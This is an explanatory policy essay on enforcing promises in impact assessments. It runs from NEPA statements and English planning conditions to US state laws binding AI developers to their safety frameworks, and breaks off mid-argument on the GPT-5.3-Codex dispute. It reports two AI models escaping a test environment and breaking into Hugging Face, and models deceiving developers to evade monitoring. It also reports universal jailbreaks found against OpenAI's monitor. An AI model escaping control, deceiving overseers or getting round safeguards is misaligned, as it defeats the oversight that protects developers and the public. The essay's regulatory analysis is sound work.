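*Enforcing the "Commitments" Made in Impact Statements*, an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, examines whether people should be able to sue when a federal agency breaks a promise made in its environmental impact statement and they are harmed as a result. In its example, an agency promises to preserve a large wetland, builds a dam, and then abandons the wetland. Plaintiffs in three similar cases sought remedies such as damages or a redesign of the project. The results favoured the defendants, though the article describes the judges' responses as confused. It recommends carefully limited relief after construction, which would protect the integrity of the NEPA process without interfering much with agencies.

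That argument has some force even for someone who accepts *Robertson*. An EIS exists so that officials and the public know what they are choosing. If they chose a dam with a wetland and got only the dam, the EIS described a project that nobody built, and the decision was less informed than it seemed. The argument is even stronger where the promise allowed the agency to skip the EIS.

Enforcement might, however, discourage agencies from promising mitigation. An agency may lawfully approve a harmful project without mitigation, so if courts enforced every measure in an EIS, a cautious agency would list fewer of them. Some commenters on the draft of the 2011 guidance similarly predicted that detailed mitigation plans would push agencies and applicants towards less comprehensive mitigation. CEQ disagreed. It replied that if agencies responded by designing less harmful projects, they would need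 less mitigation, and that this was the goal of NEPA. This is a good answer for agencies that redesign their projects, but it does not address an agency that keeps the same project and promises less mitigation.

An EIS also contains many statements that nobody means as promises. The EIS for Sandy Butte, for example, listed zoning options for a county that had not agreed to them. Predictions also turn out wrong, so agencies need a lawful way to delete an adopted measure that no longer makes sense. Enforcement has practical limits too, since a judge can order an agency to plant a wetland but is unlikely to order it to take down a dam.

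The Supreme Court has since moved further away from close supervision, telling lower courts in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to give agencies substantial deference. In passages that Scarlett quotes, the Court expressed concern that strict review had led "litigation-averse agencies" to write ever longer environmental impact statements. Making every sentence of these statements enforceable would probably make them longer still, or at least more heavily qualified.

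Most of these objections concern the EIS as a whole. They are much weaker against enforcing the shorter list of measures that an agency adopted in its decision or relied on to avoid an EIS. The agency chose those measures deliberately and had the chance to check that it could carry them out. Courts could hold it to that list without treating every option in a 150-page study as a commitment.

### Who may sue

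NEPA has no clause that lets citizens enforce it. The groups in the Methow Valley relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to review it. Plaintiffs must show an injury of their own, such as damage to a forest where they hunt or walk. They can use the Act only against the agency, not the company that holds the permit.

The Act is also more useful for challenging a decision than for challenging later inaction. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management had not monitored off-road vehicles as its land-use plan said it would. The Supreme Court held that courts can compel an agency to take only a specific action that the law requires, and that the statements in the plan did not create such a duty. A lawsuit over a neglected promise in an environmental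 impact statement would probably face the same difficulty, unless another rule made the promise binding.

Some environmental laws allow citizen suits, in which private people sue violators directly. Under the Clean Water Act, an affected citizen can sue a factory that violates its discharge permit. The citizen must first give 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently in court. But a federal appeals court held in *Atchafalaya Basinkeeper v. Chustz* (2012) that citizens cannot use this right to enforce the conditions in permits for filling wetlands, the kind of permit whose files the Government Accountability Office examined. In that court's region, someone who lives beside a failed replacement marsh has to persuade the government to act.

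### California's monitoring programmes

California's own environmental assessment law, the California Environmental Quality Act, treats promised measures very differently. It generally forbids state and local agencies to approve a project with significant effects if feasible measures would reduce those effects. In 1988 the legislature added a requirement, now in section 21081.6 of the Public Resources Code, that agencies adopting mitigation measures also adopt a programme to monitor or report on them. The programme must be designed to ensure compliance while the developer carries out the project. The section also requires agencies to make the measures "fully enforceable" through permit conditions, agreements or other means.

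In *Federation of Hillside & Canyon Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2000), a state appeals court applying this law ordered Los Angeles to set aside its approval of a framework for long-term growth. The city had relied on transport measures to handle the extra traffic, but admitted that it might never have the money for them. The court found that the city had not made the measures a condition of the development that the framework allowed, and had no adequate evidence that anyone would carry them out.

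At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service had similarly relied on measures that other bodies might never take, and it won. Under California law, that uncertainty was enough to undo the city's approval. The city adopted the framework again in 2001 with new findings and survived a second challenge. An agency in California can approve a project despite harm it cannot feasibly mitigate if it explains why the benefits outweigh the harm, so the law does not guarantee less traffic. It does make it harder for a city to take credit for measures it has no means of delivering.

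A monitoring programme has no effect until somebody carries it out, and that job usually falls to the agency that approved the project. Ambrose and colleagues' wetland scores don't test the rule, because they measure compliance with water permits. A fair test would count how many of the promised measures each developer carried out on similar projects in California and in a state without such a rule.

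### Half the measures in the East of England

In England the local planning authority, usually a council, chooses which measures to make binding. *Impact mitigation in environmental impact assessment* (Tinker, Cobb and colleagues, 2005) examined how authorities in Norfolk, Suffolk, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire made that choice for 40 approved developments, 25 of them mineral workings or waste sites. The developments' environmental statements, the English equivalent of an EIS, dated from 1988 to mid-2003. The researchers listed every mitigation measure in each statement and looked for it in the planning permission.

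The statement is not binding by itself. An authority can turn a measure into a planning condition and serve a breach of condition notice on a developer who ignores it. It can also negotiate a planning obligation, an agreement with the developer that the authority enforces through contract law. Obligations are better suited to long-term management or off-site work.

The statements contained 1,650 measures. Authorities turned 686 of them (42 per cent) into conditions and 133 (8 per cent) into obligations. The remaining 831, or half, became neither, so developers were free to ignore them. The invented quarry company lost only three of its 17 promised measures at this stage, a much smaller share than in these statements.

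There can be good reasons for leaving a measure out. Developers change their designs after writing the statement, and some measures become irrelevant. Authorities also concentrate on the measures they consider essential, and government guidance told them not to duplicate the work of other regulators, such as those that control air pollution. Tinker and colleagues did not grade the measures by importance or visit the sites, so their figures cannot show how many of the 831 mattered or how many the developers carried out anyway.

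Authorities also imposed 638 conditions and 92 obligations that did not come from the statements. These made up nearly half of the binding measures (730 of 1,549) and came from sources such as consultation with other bodies or an authority's standard list. The environment may have been better protected than you would expect from the 50 per cent figure, but the statement was a poor guide to what the developer had to do. It was a better guide on landscape, where authorities left out 28 per cent of the measures, than on noise, where they left out 60 per cent.

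Longer lists of measures did not lead to more conditions. For mineral workings and waste sites, the average statement proposed about 30 measures up to 1997 and about 40 after that. Authorities turned about 17 of them into conditions in both periods, so almost all of the increase was in optional measures. The earlier group contains only seven applications, too few to establish a trend, but the comparison is still a reason not to judge a statement by how many measures it proposes.

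An authority cannot easily solve the problem with a single condition requiring the developer to follow the statement. Such a condition is valid only if it refers to a specific section, and the measures in that section must be precise. The study also describes an older system; since 2017, the regulations have required authorities to consider imposing monitoring measures when they approve projects of this kind.

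### Data protection assessments

Outside authorities do not normally approve a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), so officials usually cannot turn its measures into conditions, as they could with a permit. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that requires DPIAs, does not expressly oblige the controller to carry out each measure the DPIA lists.

The duty to act comes mainly from other articles, which are also in UK law. Article 24 requires the controller to implement appropriate measures, update them where necessary and be able to demonstrate that its processing complies with the law. Article 25 requires it to build data protection into the design and default settings of its systems, and Article 32 requires it to provide security that suits the risk. Article 35 also requires the controller to review whether its processing matches the DPIA, where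 necessary and at least when the risk changes.

Article 5 forbids the hospital that promised a retention limit and never scheduled the deletion to keep identifiable data for longer than it needs, whatever its DPIA contains. But the DPIA is awkward evidence against the hospital, because it records how long the hospital thought it needed the data. The hospital could still defend itself by showing that it had a good reason to keep the data longer or, for a security measure, that it had used something equally good instead. That defence is harder for a developer who ignores a planning condition, because the developer must meet the condition or get the authority to change it.

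Under Article 36, a controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing if a high risk remains. If the regulator thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more if the processing is complex. It can also use its ordinary powers, including the power to ban the processing.

Under the GDPR, a controller does not have to consult the regulator before processing data if it promises measures that sufficiently reduce the risk, much as an American agency can avoid an environmental impact statement by promising mitigation. If the controller then neglects those measures, it has begun high-risk processing without the consultation that the law would otherwise have required. A regulator could reasonably treat that as a breach of Article 36 as well as of the duty to protect the data.

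People whose data the organisation handles can complain to the regulator or sue, and regulators can impose fines. But a patient who has never seen the hospital's DPIA is unlikely to know that the hospital promised to delete anything. Some newer laws require AI developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, whereas the GDPR does not expressly require organisations to comply with their DPIAs.

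### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal government rule that officials have to follow, but Parliament did not pass it as a law. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes it as a policy instrument that sets requirements for federal departments.

In the 2023 version of its directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assigns the duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or to another person chosen by the department's head. That official must publish the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before the system goes into production, apply the safeguards that the directive prescribes for the system's impact level, and set up a process for monitoring the system's outcomes. For systems at level II or above, the department must normally consult outside experts and publish their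 review or a summary of it. The official must also review and update the AIA on a schedule, as well as when the system changes.

These duties cover a standard list of safeguards for each level. The directive does not separately require a department to carry out every measure it claimed in the questionnaire. This matters most for a department whose claims have moved it from level III to level II. If it never carries out those measures, its clearest breach may be publishing an inaccurate AIA or failing to update it.

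If an institution breaches the directive, the Treasury Board may take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and that it considers appropriate. A separate compliance framework sets out consequences for institutions and individuals. None of these consequences is automatic, and the board would be disciplining part of its own government. A person refused a benefit by a non-compliant system could ask a court to review the refusal. The breach of the directive might help to show that the process was unfair, but it would probably not be enough to win the case, whereas a breach of a statute might be.

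The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision, proposed some stronger duties. Departments would have to record complaints and the occasions when staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. Before launch, they would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive's requirements. But the draft dropped the section on consequences. That section may have been redundant, since the general compliance framework could apply without it. Even so, an official who read only the revised directive would not learn what happens to a department that ignores its duties.

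## Laws that bind AI developers to their own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they write themselves. This duty resembles an English planning condition, except that the company, rather than a public authority, chooses the measures, including which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it needs. The state requires the company to publish these choices and can penalise it for departing from them.

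Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing before the release of any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but the company releases such a model after three days of testing. If the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the company has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Without that requirement, the company has mainly embarrassed itself. A competitor that never promised outside testing could release a similar model without any and would not have breached the requirement.

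California adopted this design after a stricter bill failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

The reasoning behind these laws is usually called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) similarly defends compulsory transparency as a starting point, on the grounds that AI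 changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 provides for less verification than the slogan suggests. It gives the state reports to read and a right to sue, but no power to inspect a model or order a test. Ziosi and colleagues view the law broadly favourably, but they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Some contributors to their report have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the companies' reports.

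### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too and that the state might then need another law.

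A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a model is foreseeably likely to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover a hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants, even if its developer promised to prevent this.

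The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, but the company decides what to promise on each. The topics include the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, the mitigation measures it applies as a result, and its review of those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. They also include its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its internal arrangements for making sure staff follow the framework.

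The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can make material changes without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. The law does not require an outside audit, so a company that used no outside evaluators can apparently say so and still comply. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted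 originals for five years.

### False statements, incidents and internal use

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers what a company tells journalists or customers as well as what it writes in its framework.

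An exception covers statements that a company made in good faith and that were also reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that a safety test had taken place, but had never asked the team responsible, might meet the first condition but not the second.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside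 a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

That leaves out some serious events. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news article on European enforcement, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a break-in of this kind injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion, a developer has to report it in California only if the model deceived the developer in the way just described. A higher threshold reduces the number of minor reports the state receives, but the state may then not hear about near misses, which are often the most useful warnings.

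The public will see little of what developers report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries, which are also confidential, are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a law that applied only at release would not cover this risk.

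### Whistleblowers and penalties

Because companies supply so much of this information, SB 53 relies heavily on employees who know when it is wrong. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

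Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Engineers and sales staff with no responsibility for safety incidents must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

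A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, so members of the public cannot sue to enforce the law as they can against polluters under the Clean Water Act.

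SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If a company skips a promised test on three models, a court might count one violation or three. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

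### New York and Illinois

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the New York law's maximum penalties by 90 per cent, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment also replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

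Much of the final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ban on false statements and the 30-day deadline for publishing changes. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten topics, while a California framework need only describe how the company approaches them. The Act has no whistleblower section. Unlike SB 53, it creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. That office could eventually decide how much detail is enough.

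Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

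In Illinois, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Because that section requires the company to follow its framework, the auditor will have to compare what the company did with what it promised, though the audit does not cover whether those promises were good enough. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

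| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency agrees to |
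| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Illinois's law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid a fee and filed a disclosure statement, which mostly covers ownership and contact details. The whistleblower rules also begin in 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same dates and penalties. No compulsory audit reports will therefore be available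 before 2028.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will release their models in those states as well as elsewhere. This is probably right for the published framework, since a company has little reason to write three versions. The standard will tend to follow the strictest of the three laws on each point, such as New York's "in detail" wording and Illinois's audit requirement.

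### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they have promised to. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks they must address. This is a wider range than California's. Developers of general-purpose models, advanced or not, must normally also document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

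The EU's version of the safety framework appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to writing a framework, carrying it out, keeping it up to date and giving the Commission's AI Office access to it. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the Act, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Breaking a promise in the framework is therefore not a separate offence, as it is in California, but it would probably be good evidence that the developer had failed to mitigate a risk. (More than 180 organisations have signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

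The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, as Gao sets out, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures, make a developer withdraw a model, and impose fines. Members of the public and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the office, and whistleblowers have a confidential channel. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, but the delay does not affect these powers.

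The maximum EU fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figures. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three American states.

The office may struggle to use these powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

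### Attempts to replace the state laws

The American laws could be short-lived. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. An agency would have to persuade a court to block the law, or Congress would have to pass one that overrides it. New York and Illinois both went ahead with their laws after the order.

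In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more often than Illinois will. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

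A Senate draft that emerged in September would also override state AI laws. In their place, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, so a company could breach it while keeping every promise in its framework.

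Both were drafts, and in November Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with these questions. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision but requires the federal substitute to include independent audits.

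### Does the duty reward weak promises?

The main objection to legally requiring AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks is that a company can avoid violations by making fewer promises. Critics of making environmental impact statements enforceable raised the same worry about federal agencies.

Developers have an incentive to make vague promises. Consider a hypothetical developer that could promise either two weeks of outside testing before every major release or outside testing "where practicable". It plans ten releases and expects commercial pressure to cut the testing short on two of them. Under California's SB 53, the firm promise exposes it to two violations and up to $2 million in penalties. The vague promise exposes it to almost no penalties, and the law gives it no credit for choosing the firm one. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first public allegation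 that a developer had breached SB 53, has already given company lawyers a reason to read their frameworks closely.

The small penalty limits this effect, however. Two million dollars is at most 0.4 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. If that is too little to make a company keep an expensive promise, it is probably also too little to make the company withdraw one. Lawsuits and bad publicity may worry executives more than the fine. The objection would become more serious if a legislature raised the penalties and changed nothing else.

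All three laws specify what a safety framework must cover, but they don't guarantee that its safeguards are strong. SB 53 requires ten topics, including the theft of model weights, and a company that fails to publish a compliant framework violates the law. This prevents a company from publishing only a page of good intentions. However, a company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, describe that threshold clearly, and still comply. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. More detail would make promises easier to check, but it wouldn't necessarily make the safeguards stronger.

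The ban on misleading statements also provides some protection against developers weakening their frameworks to reduce their legal risk. A developer that does this cannot safely keep telling customers that it has strict safeguards, so it loses some of the public credit for having them.

Another reply is that publication lets people compare companies, and no company wants to look the most careless. The California Legislature relied partly on this idea when it found that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. METR has compared twelve companies' policies, and Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their White House commitments. Neither exercise shows that a low-ranking company improved as a result.

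The history before SB 53 is mixed on this point. Major developers published frameworks when no law required them to, which suggests that reputation or conviction had some influence. But they risked little by making promises then, because breaking one carried no specific penalty. The legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, so publicity alone had not brought all developers up to the standard of the best. Developers have also loosened some of their frameworks, though competition could explain that just as well as the law.

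Buyers and insurers might reward stronger promises. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could prefer the one with the firmer framework, and an insurer could charge that supplier a lower premium. This is plausible because both would lose money if a model failed badly, but there is little evidence for it yet. It also fits these laws poorly, because the frameworks deal with catastrophes that would mostly hurt people other than the customer, while a hospital is likely to care more about whether the model gets a drug dose right.

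The objection applies much less in the EU, where a developer with a weak framework still has to mitigate systemic risks and the AI Office can order it to do more. The drawback is that officials have to judge for themselves whether a safeguard is adequate, which requires more expertise than checking whether a company followed its own framework.

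## Whether a commitment is worded so that a breach can be shown

A developer's legal duty to follow its own framework can be enforced only if the framework is specific enough that someone can show a breach. A company that promises "appropriate" testing can defend almost any test it runs as appropriate.

### The parts of a checkable commitment

A commitment is checkable if a critic and a supporter of the company, looking at the same evidence, would agree on whether the company kept it. To meet this test, the wording usually has to specify the *trigger* (the event or measurement that brings the duty into force), the *action* that must follow, a *deadline*, a *responsible person*, and the *evidence* that will let outsiders see what happened.

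Take an invented promise with none of these parts: "We will carry out appropriate external testing of our most capable models where practicable."

A commitment triggered by the phrase "most capable" is unclear because the phrase depends on which models the company has in mind. A drafter could replace the phrase with a score, such as solving half the tasks in a named test of laboratory knowledge. The duty should also apply if the company never ran that test, because otherwise the company could avoid the duty by skipping the test.

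A commitment to "appropriate external testing" could mean hiring one consultant for an afternoon. A checkable commitment would require, for example, that two outside teams each spend ten working days trying to get past the model's safeguards.

The words "where practicable" let a company skip a commitment when it is short of time, so the drafter replaces them with a deadline. The deadline should cover wide internal use as well as release.

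Somebody senior then has to sign a statement that the tests took place, which prevents each team from assuming that another team ran them. Finally, the company has to publish the evidence. The finished commitment might read:

> If a model solves at least half the tasks in the named test, or if we have not run that test, two outside teams will each spend ten working days trying to get past its safeguards. They will finish before anyone else outside the company, or more than 100 employees, can use the model. Our chief safety officer will sign a statement that this happened, and on the day of release we will publish it with the teams' names, dates and results.

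A company that released such a model after three days of testing would now clearly be in breach. But it could still release a model that failed every test, because it promised only to run them. To prevent that, the commitment also needs to specify a result that the safeguards must achieve.

### Setting a standard when the details have to wait

California's environmental law deals with a similar gap, because agencies often approve a project before anyone can work out exactly how to reduce its harm. The *California Code of Regulations* generally forbids agencies to put off writing mitigation measures, but lets them settle the specific details after approval if settling them earlier is impractical or infeasible. The agency must then commit itself to the mitigation, adopt specific performance standards that the mitigation will achieve, and identify the types of action that could achieve them.

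A performance standard sets the required result and leaves the method open. For example, an agency could require that a factory's noise at the nearest house never exceed 45 decibels at night, and let an engineer choose later between a wall and quieter fans. Without the number, officials would approve the factory without knowing how much noise the neighbours would hear. The owner would design the noise controls after getting the permit, and an inspector would have no limit to compare with a meter reading.

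The law firm Nossaman's *Double-Take* contrasts two California cases on this rule. In the Mount Shasta case, the court upheld measures for a wood-fired power plant even though the county had postponed their details. In *Preserve Wild Santee*, the court rejected a city's plan for a nature preserve beside a new housing development. The Quino checkerspot, an endangered butterfly, needed active management of the preserve's vegetation, but the city had set no performance standard for that work and had left it to the manager's discretion. The court objected that the work was "not guaranteed to occur at any particular time"; a manager who did nothing for years could have claimed to be following the plan.

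A county lost on the same ground in *Sierra Club v County of Kern* because it had postponed its air-quality measures without firmly committing to specific performance standards. The court did accept the county's approach to greenhouse gases.

Commitments in AI safety frameworks are often worded too vaguely for a breach to be shown. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires only that the safeguards for a model at the High threshold "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI decides internally how effective each safeguard must be, and the framework does not fix those levels in advance. An appendix gives examples of safeguards and tests, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as "a definitive checklist".

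OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports two searches for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Testers hired by OpenAI found six in 1,375 hours of work on one automated monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, and that one succeeded on 77.8 per cent of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests when given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, partly because it expected to detect and ban people who used such techniques. That judgement may be correct, but because the commitment contains no figure, nobody outside the company can show that the judgement breaches it.

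### Twelve frameworks scored

OpenAI's wording is fairly typical of the industry, and more detailed than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process, with each of these four areas counting equally. Scores on each criterion ran from zero, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent for the highest possible standard. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency.

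The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted its competitors' best-scoring provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so much of the weakness is in areas where better provisions already exist. However, the best provisions may be easier to write than to carry out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers had the top score, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to do what they publish.

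An assessment of AI companies' frameworks found that vague commitments often make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. xAI, for instance, said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Because "may" does not require a shutdown, xAI could not breach this commitment whatever it did. Every framework assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept.

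Some commitments were much clearer. Naver, a South Korean company, said it would evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, committed to a yearly external audit of its compliance. An outsider who could see the dates of the evaluations and audits could check both promises.

The 18 per cent is not the share of commitments that outsiders can check. Many criteria concern other things, such as whether the company has a risk officer, so a short framework with a few precise promises would score badly. Detailed wording also earns points even if the company sets its danger threshold too high to ever be triggered. The researchers belong to SaferAI, which helped to write the third-ranked framework, G42's. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

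### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had omitted safeguards its framework required, and had therefore broken the California law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A breach looks easy to show at first, because the framework lists its thresholds and the corresponding safeguards in a table.

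For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The neighbouring column of risks includes models that could get round OpenAI's controls, but only "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

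OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports both sides. With its unstated steps filled in, the Midas Project's argument runs as follows:

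1. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for any large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.
3. OpenAI deployed it internally on a large scale.
4. OpenAI did not have the required safeguards in place.
5. OpenAI therefore broke its framework.

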